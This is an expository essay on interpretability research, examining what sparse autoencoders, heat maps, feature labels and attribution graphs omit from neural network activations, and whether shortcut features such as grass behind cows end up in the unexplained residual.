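# What compressed explanations of neural networks leave out

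## Summaries, residuals and shortcuts: the basic ideas

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an animal, through a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the chain until the outputs fit a large set of examples, so nobody writes the chain by hand or knows in detail how the finished network works. Interpretability researchers try to explain how it works. Their explanations have to be short enough to read, so they are nearly always much shorter than the network and leave things out. The omitted details may be unimportant, or they may include cues that the network relies on but shouldn't.

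### Two networks from the inside

A neural network does its arithmetic in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer and computes a new list. The list a layer computes for one input is called an activation.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained an image classifier to name the animals in pictures from camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The classifier receives each picture as a grid of 299 by 299 pixels. Early layers in such networks mostly respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns. The classifier's last layer gives a score to each of fifteen kinds of animal.

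A language model does something similar with text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which takes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns one new token at a time. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it returns "Austin". Some of its layers process each position in the text separately, while others, the attention layers, move information between positions. The model therefore has an activation for every position at every layer.

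A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "there is grass here" or "this is about Texas". Many researchers assume that a feature is a direction among the activations, meaning that when the property is present, the network adds some multiple of a fixed list of numbers to the activation. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) write the activation h as roughly f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where each w is a direction and each f is the strength of one feature. The assumption has exceptions; days of the week, for example, seem to lie on a circle in two dimensions. Even where it holds, a network can represent more features than its activation has numbers. The directions then overlap, and a single unit (one number in the activation) may respond to several unrelated things.

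To find out whether an activation carries a particular property, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activation. A probe can only test for a property that researchers have already named. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties can be read even from networks with random, untrained weights, so finding the grass with a probe does not show that the network uses it.

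### Five kinds of summary

A summary is any shorter, readable stand-in for a network's internals. Heat maps, the oldest kind in wide use for images, colour the regions of a picture that count most towards an output. *Grad-CAM* (2016) measures how strongly the score for one class, such as "cow", depends on each of the many grids of numbers in a late layer, then weights the grids by that measure and adds them up. For two standard classifiers, this reduces all the grids to a single 14 by 14 map of 196 numbers. The map shows where the evidence is but not what kind it is, so a hot patch over a cow's flank could mean its outline or the texture of its hide.

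A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a learned dictionary for activations. It has many more entries, called latents, than an activation has numbers, but it rebuilds each activation h from only a few of them. The reconstruction is ĥ = c + z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …, where c is a constant, every D is a fixed direction and nearly all the weights z are zero. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ while keeping the number of active latents small. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google. One of these SAEs has about 16,000 latents, of which about 60 are active on an average token, so it represents an activation of a few thousand numbers with about 60 latents and their weights. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a feature of the network, but this has to be shown case by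 case.

A latent is only a direction, so people need a label to interpret it. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method, which is to collect texts on which the latent is strongly active and texts on which it is not, then ask a language model what the first group has in common. The same method works for an ordinary unit. The label reduces the response to every possible input to a phrase. In one of their examples, a latent from an SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress has a label about criticising Congress for inaction. The texts that activate it include the old saying that evil triumphs when good men do nothing. Perhaps the label is too narrow, and the latent responds to talk of inaction by anyone.

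Labels and latents describe what is present at one point in the network, while a graph of a computation is meant to show how one thing leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace part of the model with a more readable substitute, then draw a graph for one prompt of how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. For the Dallas prompt, the simplified graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which joins "capital" on the way to "Austin". A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. To simplify it, a pruning algorithm keeps the influential ones, which with the default settings cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the behaviour explained by 20%. The researchers then merge related nodes by hand. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph shows what information moved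 between positions but not why it moved. Whatever the substitute fails to reproduce goes into error nodes, which have no label.

Finally, some explanations are written in words. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account for general readers, reports that the text is hundreds of tokens long for each activation. That is much longer than a two-word label, but the reconstructor still has to recover the whole activation from a few paragraphs of prose.

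### What remains after subtraction

SAEs and NLAs have a convenient property. Both return an activation, so one can subtract it from the original and look at the difference. That difference is the residual:

e = h − ĥ

Engels and colleagues call the part of the activations that an SAE fails to explain its "dark matter". A heat map or a label doesn't reconstruct the activations, so an investigator can't find what it leaves out by subtraction and has to use another method, for instance changing the image and observing the output.

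The usual score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues define it as

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation, the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers (square each number, add them up, take the root), and both averages run over many inputs. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Giving the mean activation every time scores 0. The fraction unexplained (FVU) is one minus the FVE.

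In a toy layer, each activation has only three numbers, and the mean activation is h̄ = (2, 1, 0). For each photograph, the first number is 4 above or below its mean, the second 2 and the third 1, and the three vary independently. One photograph gives h = (6, 3, 1). Suppose a summary reproduces the first two numbers and uses the mean for the third, so that ĥ = (6, 3, 0). The residual is e = (0, 0, 1), with squared length 1. The activation differs from the mean by (4, 2, 1), with squared length 16 + 4 + 1 = 21. Every other photograph gives the same two squared lengths, so the averages are also 1 and 21, and the FVE is 1 − 1/21, or about 0.95.

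If the next layer uses only the third number, this summary contains nothing that the output depends on, despite its excellent score. Another summary keeps the second and third numbers and fills in the mean for the first. It gives ĥ = (2, 3, 1), a residual of (4, 0, 0) and an FVE of 1 − 16/21, or about 0.24, which is a poor score even though the summary contains everything the next layer uses. The formula doesn't take into account what the network does with an activation, so a high FVE cannot by itself show that the residual is unimportant, and a large residual may have no effect on the output.

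### Small, rare or unnoticed

People who worry about the residual often say that it holds the "low-salience" signals. The phrase covers at least three different things.

Trained networks can also have signals that are small in the activations, like the third number above. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It made no errors on either property on new data, and both required the same kind of yes-or-no decision from the last layer before the output. Yet the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for only about 5%.

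A signal can also be rare in the data. Rare signals tend to have small variance, partly because a feature that adds a length a to the activation in a fraction p of inputs contributes a variance of a²p(1 − p). A feature of length 10 that occurs in one photograph in a thousand contributes about 0.1, while a feature of length 1 that occurs in half the photographs contributes 0.25. But a rare feature isn't necessarily weak, since it may well be the largest part of the activation when it does occur. Lampinen and colleagues also report that networks tend to give more variance to properties that are more common in their training data.

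The remaining sense concerns what people notice or mention. Some signals are hard to see. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) lists fine-grained image patterns, almost invisible to the human eye, among the cues that classifiers use. Other signals are easy to see but go unmentioned. Grass may cover most of a photograph of a cow in a meadow, and it appears in many such photographs, but someone asked what the picture shows will say "a cow". The signal can still be strong inside the network. Beery and colleagues show a picture of this kind for which a commercial recognition service scored "pasture" and "grass" at 0.99, the same as "cow".

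The relevant sense probably depends on the kind of summary. Minimising squared error pushes an SAE to neglect small variance, but not to neglect background such as grass. A description in words may instead omit the grass, if the writer, human or machine, has learned to mention only the animal.

### Cows on grass

A spurious feature is a property that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't part of what defines it. A shortcut is a spurious feature that the model relies on. If cows stand on grass in most of the training photographs, grass is a spurious feature for "cow", and a classifier that detects grass will get most of those photographs right but fail on a cow on a beach. Beery and colleagues tried two such beach pictures on an image recognition service, and "cow" was missing from the top five labels for both, though "mammal" appeared for one. A shortcut can also make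 a model report something that isn't there. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that described green hills with no animals on them as a herd of grazing sheep.

The three photographs are an illustration, but the same study also took measurements using camera traps. The classifier named the wrong animal in 19% of pictures from cameras used in training and in 41% of pictures from new places. It may have learned the backgrounds, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. When the researchers cropped the pictures to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background, the error still more than doubled, from 8% to 20%. Lighting and camera type also differ between places and could contribute.

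*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues define it by test results, as a decision rule that succeeds on data like the training data and fails on data that differ systematically. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses probabilities, defining a spurious feature as one that adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none once the model is in use. Taken literally, this definition excludes the grass if every training photograph shows the animal clearly, even though a network may still use the grass, because the animal already determines the answer and the grass can add no information.

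The definitions above are closer to those in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), which starts from the task. People decide which features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a correlation between the answer and anything else is spurious. Whether a background is spurious therefore depends on the task. If the task is to sort pictures of birds by habitat, the water is relevant and any correlation between habitat and the bird's shape is spurious. Even when the task is to name the animal, a person who sees a blurry brown shape on a hillside will reasonably guess "cow" before "seal". So finding that a model uses the background is not enough to show that it takes a shortcut, because someone also has to specify what the model was meant to do.

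### Four claims to keep apart

The suspicion that readable summaries hide a network's shortcuts bundles together four claims:

1. Omission is systematic: summaries drop the same kinds of signal again and again.
2. The omitted part affects the network's behaviour.
3. The omitted part contains shortcuts.
4. The omitted part contains more shortcuts than the explained part does.

The way the tools work gives reason to expect systematic omissions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) argues that an autoencoder trained on squared error will favour high-variance features and may neglect others that play an important part in the computation. To test whether the omitted part affects the model's behaviour, one has to remove or alter it and see whether the output changes. Even a large change would not show that the model uses a shortcut,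 because the residual might contain good evidence, such as the faint outline of a horn. To find a shortcut there, one has to identify a particular feature in the residual, show that the model relies on it and argue that it is spurious for the task.

The claim that shortcuts are concentrated in the omitted part also requires comparing the rate of shortcuts there with the rate in the captured part. A summary might capture 80 of a network's 100 features and miss 20. If 16 of the captured features and 4 of the missed ones are shortcuts, the rate is one in five in both parts. But if the comparison is by variance, and the missed features account for only 5% of it, they would hold 20% of the shortcuts, four times their share of the variance, and shortcuts would look concentrated in the residual.

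## Why compression drops weak, rare and dense signals: theory and artificial data

SAE training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction while penalizing, or sometimes capping, how many latents are active and how strongly. In simple cases, one can work out by hand which signals survive this training. In artificial data, experimenters choose the features, so they can also count how many an SAE finds. The results are a rough guide to what a real model's residual is likely to contain.

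### Squared error and variance

Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, the first with variance 99 and the second with variance 1, and a summary can keep only one. The average squared error is then the variance of the number it drops. Keeping the first number leaves an error of 1 out of a total variance of 100, which is an FVE of 0.99. Now let the network's output be 0.1 times the first number plus 2 times the second. The first contributes 0.1² × 99 = 0.99 to the output's variance, and the second contributes 2² × 1 = 4. So about 80% of the output's variance (4 out of 4.99) comes from the dropped number.

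Ordinary training does little to stop a network from representing a signal with a small activation, since the next layer can multiply that activation by a large weight.

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the few directions with the largest variance. It is the best linear summary by squared error, so it shows the effect most clearly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* tests this on the kind of small network described earlier, which learned to output an easy and a hard property of its input. The input is a string of 32 bits, the easy property is the value of a single bit, and the hard one is whether the number of ones among four other bits is odd. With only the top two principal components of its activations, the network still got the easy property right every time, but its answers on the hard one were no better than chance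 until at least four components were kept. Training the network on more easy properties pushed the hard one into still later components. The researchers could also flip the network's answer on the hard property with a much smaller change to the activations than the easy one needed, as one would expect if the next layer gives the small direction a large weight.

### Weak signals

The original way to keep an SAE sparse is to add a penalty proportional to the total activity of its latents. Take one feature of strength a, and a latent that points exactly in its direction. Training then favours the activity z, which can't be negative, that minimises

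(a − z)² + λz

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The slope of this expression is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. If that is negative, the best choice is zero, so z = max(0, a − λ/2). With λ = 1, a signal of strength 0.4 vanishes and a signal of strength 3 shrinks to 2.5.

The residual contains all of the weak signal, but also half a unit of the strong one on every input where the strong one occurs. A residual can therefore contain a lot that is left over from features the summary has captured. Detecting the grass with a probe trained on the residual doesn't by itself show that the summary missed it.

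Several newer designs avoid the shrinkage. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold, sets activity below it to zero and leaves activity above it unchanged. If the penalty is a fixed λ per active latent, keeping a signal of strength a adds λ to the loss and dropping it adds a², so the SAE drops signals weaker than √λ and keeps stronger ones at full strength. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps the k most active latents on each input. Whether it keeps a signal therefore depends on what else is present, so a faint outline that makes the top k in a plain picture may miss it in a crowded one.

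### Rare and dense signals

A dictionary also has a limited number of entries. If a feature of strength a occurs in a fraction p of inputs, leaving it out costs about p·a² in average squared error. Giving it a latent isn't free either. On each input where the feature occurs, the shrinkage leaves an error of λ²/4, and the penalty adds λ(a − λ/2). Subtracting these from a² gives the amount that the latent saves:

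saving = p(a − λ/2)²

for any a above λ/2. The table shows the result for four signals with λ = 1.

| Signal | Strength a | How often it occurs | Error if omitted | Saving from a latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and occasional | 10 | 1 input in 100 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Strong and rare | 10 | 1 input in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Weak | 0.4 | 1 input in 20 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Dense | 1 | every input | 1 | 0.25 |

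When latents are scarce, almost any more common signal gets one before the rare signal does. The rare signal would need a strength of about 100 to save as much as the occasional signal.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a more general version. It assumes that every activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed list, that the features have broadly similar strengths, and that no two always occur together. Under these assumptions, if a dictionary has room for m features and its squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. If frequencies fall off as one over the square of a feature's rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows with the square root of m, so quadrupling the dictionary's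 size only doubles that number. The bound is probably pessimistic, since dictionaries in the paper's simulations recovered far more features than it guarantees.

Real SAEs seem to behave roughly this way. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE, and more common features were more likely to persist. Larger SAEs mostly added a longer tail of specific features. This is fairly good evidence that smaller SAEs systematically omit rarer features, at least in this kind of model.

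In the table, the dense signal and the occasional one would each add 1 to the squared error if left out, but the dense one saves much less because it incurs the penalty on every input. If V = p·a², the saving is (√V − (λ/2)√p)², which falls as p rises for a fixed V. With λ = 2, the dense signal saves nothing, while the occasional one saves 0.81.

The constant c in the reconstruction accounts for any signal that never changes. A signal that takes a different value on every input, such as the overall brightness of a photograph, also needs latents. An SAE can set c to the darkest value and use one latent for everything above it, or set c to the average and use two latents with opposite directions, one for brighter pictures and one for darker ones. Either way, reproducing the brightness keeps some latent active on almost every input, and in a TopK SAE that latent takes up one of the k places.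 Researchers have inferred a dense component in the residuals of real language models.

### Absorption

A feature can also be missing from the list of active latents even when the reconstruction is perfect. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this absorption and shows that a sparsity penalty encourages it whenever one feature implies another.

For example, a general feature, "starts with S", might have direction g, and a specific one, "is the word *short*", direction s. Both directions have length 1, and they are at right angles. The activation for "sun" contains g, and the activation for "short" contains g + s. In the readable solution, a general latent measures g and adds g to the reconstruction, and a specific latent does the same for s. Both latents have activity 1 on "short", for a total activity of 2.

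Chanin and colleagues then vary the solution by a number δ between 0 and 1. The general latent now measures g − δs, and the specific latent adds s + δg to the reconstruction. On "sun" nothing changes. On "short" the general latent has activity 1 − δ and the specific one still has 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s

which is exactly right whatever δ is. The total activity, however, is only 2 − δ. The penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the general latent is off for "short" and the specific latent supplies both directions. If "short" makes up 1% of the inputs and other words with S make up 10%, average activity falls from 0.12 to 0.11. That is a small gain, but it costs nothing in accuracy. Many SAEs fix the length of every latent's direction at 1, in which case the specific latent needs an activity of about 1.41 to supply g + s. This is still less than 2.

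The researchers checked the argument by training SAEs with four latents on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. Absorption appeared when one feature (the specific one) occurred only alongside another (the general one). If the general feature varied in strength, absorption was partial. The general latent then activated at about a fifth of its usual level when both features were at full strength, and not at all when the general feature dropped to three quarters of full strength. A weak form of absorption remained even when the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time.

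They found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. One latent in an SAE for its third layer looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it is off for "short", and a latent for that particular word is on instead. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers took the "starts with S" direction out of the "short" latent, removing that latent no longer had much effect. So the model was using the first-letter information, and the SAE had reproduced it, but in a latent whose label doesn't include spelling.

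This could hide shortcuts. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, "cow" almost implies "grass", and an SAE can activate fewer latents by letting the cow latent supply the grass direction. The grass latent would then be off in the very pictures where grass helps produce the answer "cow", and the residual would show no sign of the omission. None of the toy experiments included a shortcut, so this is a prediction from the mechanism.

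Results differ on whether larger dictionaries help. Chanin and colleagues detected absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and the rate increased with the number of latents. But Peng and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large dictionary recovers general and specific features together, and they report cases where a general latent deteriorates and later returns. In an SAE with 512 latents for one embedding model, the latent for the initial letter "a" was active in 96% of cases beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, "ab" had its own latent and the "a" latent was active in 24% of those cases. The "a" latent recovered at the largest dictionary sizes.

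The two results may be largely compatible, because a large dictionary probably helps only if enough of its latents can be active at once. Peng and colleagues allowed their largest SAEs four times as many active latents as their smallest, and the dip disappeared when they allowed the small ones the same number. In the tests by Chanin and colleagues, absorption was worst in SAEs that combined many latents with few active ones.

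### Hedging and cancellation

Absorption needs a latent for each feature. When there are fewer latents than features, squared error alone produces a different fault, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. Suppose a general feature g occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with a specific feature s in another 10%, and a single latent uses the same direction for measuring and reconstructing. If the latent points exactly along g, the average squared error is 0.10, because it misses s in a tenth of the inputs. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards s reduces the error to about 0.07. The tilted latent restores roughly a third of s where s is present, but it also adds more than a quarter of s to inputs that contain only g.

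A sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because the tilt doesn't make the latent active more often. If the two features tend to exclude each other, the latent picks up a negative amount of the missing one. Chanin and colleagues also measured hedging in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents and checking how far the existing ones moved in the new latents' directions. Hedging was much worse in small dictionaries, but every SAE showed some, even with 65,536 latents. Making a dictionary smaller to reduce absorption will therefore tend to increase hedging.

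Allowing too few latents to be active has a similar effect. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built an artificial model with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only 5 latents at a time. Its latents were mixtures of features, and its average squared error was 2.73. An SAE they built by hand from the true features, with the same limit, had an error of 4.88. Under these conditions, training moves away from the correct dictionary, which they prove isn't even a local minimum of the expected error. They also argue that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active latents. If so, comparing SAEs by FVE at a fixed level of sparsity could lead researchers to discard the one whose latents better match the true features.

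Features can also disappear by cancelling each other out. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study SAEs without any sparsity penalty and find that features still shrink or vanish when their directions overlap. In one of their examples, an activation of two numbers carries three features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The feature of strength 0.5 alone sets the first number, and the other two push the second number in opposite directions. The activation is therefore (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE assigns the three features strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the weakest feature look like the strongest.

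It isn't obvious that the SAE causes this error. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), the SAE reconstructs it exactly, and a later layer that receives only this activation can't distinguish strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 from 0.2 and 0 either. In the other example, the network loses some of the information and the SAE loses more. Three directions at 120 degrees to one another have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The true strengths can't be recovered from the activation, because adding the same amount to all three leaves it unchanged. But strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would have reproduced the activation exactly, and the SAE misses the 0.2 as well.

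Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only for features so sparse that hardly any two occur together. A simple case in the survey by Shi and colleagues agrees with this. When two features share a single number, a decoder with a threshold can read both back almost perfectly if they are rare enough, whereas any purely linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. Neither result guarantees recovery of less sparse features. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* makes the stronger point that even an exact reconstruction with the correct dictionary does not guarantee the correct feature strengths.

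### Counting recovered features

Each derivation isolates one effect, but a trained SAE is subject to all of them at once. Measuring the combined result requires data with known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of which were active on a typical input. They gave their SAEs exactly 3,200 latents and a target of exactly 20 active ones, which a real user would not know to choose. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity with it above 0.8 (identical directions score 1 and directions at right angles score 0).

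In one version of the test, all features were equally common. Three of the four designs reached an FVE of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of these three, found 3 of the 3,200. It keeps the most active latents across a whole batch of inputs, so the number can vary from one input to the next. TopK, which strictly limits the number of active latents for every input, found 99.9% of the features.

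Neither rarity nor dictionary size explains this failure, since all features were equally common and the dictionary was large enough. Many wrong dictionaries seem to reconstruct such data tolerably well, and most of the designs seem to learn one of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit allows fewer of these alternatives. The same paper compares trained SAEs on real models with SAEs that have frozen random parts, which raises a similar doubt about the usual scores.

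In the other version, frequencies ranged from about 1 input in 16 to 1 in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers find in practice. All four designs had an FVE of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. FVE doesn't reflect the missed features partly because rare features account for so few occurrences. The most common 8% of features account for a little over half of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%, so an SAE could miss the other 57% completely and lose only about one occurrence in seventy.

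Such failures depend on the training method and the data. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) used a different training algorithm and recovered nearly all of 4,096 artificial features from activations of 128 numbers. Its problem was easier, with three features per input instead of twenty and no tail of rare features. Still, together with the TopK result, it shows that squared error and a large overcomplete dictionary don't always lead to failure.

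*SynthSAEBench* (2026) makes artificial data more lifelike by letting features vary in frequency and strength. The frequencies follow a power law by default because concepts in natural data do so. Like the derivations above, it notes that very rare features are hard to learn and that very common ones dominate the error. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version of SynthSAEBench with 16,384 features and scores SAEs both by comparing directions and by checking whether a latent is active on the same inputs as its feature. Under absorption, a general latent that has lost "short" still points in exactly the right direction, so a comparison of directions, like the one Korznikov and colleagues used, would count it as fully recovered.

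### Chess and Othello

Board games fall between artificial data and ordinary language. The network learns from real sequences, but researchers can use the state of the board to list many properties the network should represent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models whose only input is lists of moves. The chess model learned from 16 million human games, and 99.8% of the moves it proposes are legal, which would be difficult to achieve without keeping track of the pieces.

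They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and compared the latents with properties such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these, one for each combination of piece and square. For every property, they found the latent that detects it best and scored that latent by F1, which combines how often the property is present when the latent is active with how often the latent is active when the property is present. A perfect detector scores 1. Coverage is the average of these scores over all properties. They also tried to reconstruct the whole board from the latents that are right about some property at least 95% of the time.

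| | Chess: coverage | Chess: board reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The reconstruction score suggests that the SAE latents keep most of the chess model's information about the board. Coverage alone would suggest a loss of about half, but the part missing altogether is closer to the gap between 0.85 and 0.98. The information that remains is scattered across latents. For example, several latents may each indicate a knight on f3 in some positions, while none does so in all of them. This would be expected if specific latents take over parts of a general feature, although the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

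The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because each probe is trained on labelled examples, while the SAE has to find the properties without labels. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the list of properties themselves. The chess model may represent the board partly in terms that no chess player would think of, and an SAE that captured those terms would not score higher for it.

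### Are shortcuts dropped last?

There is a good argument that the most familiar shortcuts will be among the last things compression drops, even though a shortcut could easily end up in the residual or under a misleading label. Networks tend to learn simple properties first, and in most of the experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, simple properties took up more of the variance. Shortcuts are often simple. For example, detecting green takes less computation than recognising a cow from any angle. A summary that favours variance will therefore keep the green and drop the finer parts of cow recognition, so shortcuts will be underrepresented in the residual.

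The bias is persistent. In the network with the easy and hard bits, the variance of the easy property kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew especially fast while the network was learning the hard one. Teaching the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Lampinen and colleagues think part of the remaining gap arises because a complicated property can be computed in many ways. A network can mix several of them, which spreads the property thinly over many directions.

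One of the experiments comes close to shortcut learning. The researchers trained new classifiers on the activations of networks that had learned both the easy and the hard property, using a label that the two properties predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one, which also had the larger variance. In the example with variances of 99 and 1, the next stage used the signal with the smaller variance. That example shows this is possible, but the experiment is some evidence that the next stage usually uses the signal with the larger variance.

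The rule has exceptions. In plain convolutional networks trained to report the colour, texture and shape of objects in artificial images, colour took up the most variance. In ResNets, whose layers add their results to a running total, shape took up the most, even though these networks also learned colour first. In the encoder half of some transformers, sentence structure took up more variance than simpler properties of the words. Some combinations of training settings also reversed the bias in small networks. These experiments measured variance and principal components, not what an SAE recovers.

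A shortcut can be simple and still have little variance. A watermark that appears in one photograph in a thousand is easy to detect, but by the frequency argument an SAE is unlikely to give it a latent. The tint of a particular camera's pictures is also easy to detect, but every photograph has some tint, so the signal may be dense enough for a sparsity penalty to suppress. Grass behind cows is common and prominent, so an SAE will probably reproduce it, though perhaps as part of a latent that people label "cow".

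The training formula doesn't refer to the task, so training will treat a shortcut the same as a legitimate feature with the same strength, frequency and correlations. The theory gives good reason to expect systematic omissions and shows that the omitted part can affect behaviour. Whether the omitted part contains more shortcuts than the explained part depends on how common and strong shortcuts are in a given model, and these quantities are inputs to the theorems.

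They also assume that activations are sums of a few fixed directions. Lampinen and colleagues discuss an extreme counterexample, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting them. The patterns in such a system can have little visible relation to what it computes. Trained networks are unlikely to be that opaque, but their true features are usually unknown, so researchers have to test the assumption indirectly. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different collections of text and found that between 26% and 59% of the directions matched from one collection to another, compared with at most 15% for PCA. Such agreement would be hard to explain if there were no common features. The directions that didn't match could be features that are common in only one of the collections, or mixtures like those that hedging produces. They could also mean that the assumption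 holds for only part of the activation.

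## How large the residual is in trained language models

Nobody has a list of the features that a real language model uses, so researchers can't count how many a summary misses, although they can with artificial data. They measure the size of the residual instead. Published figures vary from under 2% to about 75%, mostly because they are percentages of different things.

### What the percentages divide by

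The FVU is a share of the activations' variance. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) use almost the same ratio in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* and call it normalised error.

"Loss recovered" measures the effect on the model's predictions instead. A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers replace an activation with its reconstruction, let the later layers run as usual and see how far the loss rises. To turn the rise into a percentage they need a worst case, which is often the loss after replacing the activation with zeros:

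loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.2 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and reaches 12 when zeros replace them. The SAE then recovers 98% of the gap between the worst case and the normal loss. Other researchers use the mean activation instead of zeros as the worst case. If that gives a loss of 4, the same SAE recovers only 90%, so Shi and colleagues warn against comparing scores with different denominators.

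Replacing activations with zeros damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction can score well by comparison. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure. But with the SAE in place, GPT-4's loss was about what would be expected of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. They consider this comparison by training compute more natural.

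Loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole output distribution p with the distribution q it produces after the substitution. It sums p log(p/q) over all tokens. Suppose the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.6, "Dallas" 0.3 and "Houston" 0.1, and the substitution swaps the last two. If the next token is "Austin", the loss is unchanged, but the divergence is about 0.22. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit, so it isn't a percentage.

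Each term in the sum has p as a factor, so unlikely tokens add little even when their probabilities change tenfold. This may make compact explanations look more complete than they are. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a given size that best reproduces a model's full output. A small part, mostly in the early layers, was enough to reconstruct the head of the distribution (the most likely tokens). An explanation limited to that part could have a low divergence and still omit much of what determines the less likely tokens.

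### Error nodes and the scores of graphs

Graphs of a computation need their own measures. Ameisen and colleagues replace the layers that process each position separately with a readable substitute, a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input. Each latent in their transcoder can contribute to its own layer and all later layers of this kind.

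An error node holds the difference between a layer's true output and the transcoder's prediction at one position in one prompt. With the error nodes added, the graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. But error nodes have outgoing connections and no incoming ones, so the graph shows how the error affects later nodes but not what produced it.

To score a graph, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the connections and scale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. The replacement score is based on a random walk backwards from the output, which picks an input at each step with probability equal to its weight. The walk stops at a prompt token or an error node, because neither has inputs, and the score is the probability that it stops at a token. The completeness score is the share of a node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the graph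 with more weight for influential nodes.

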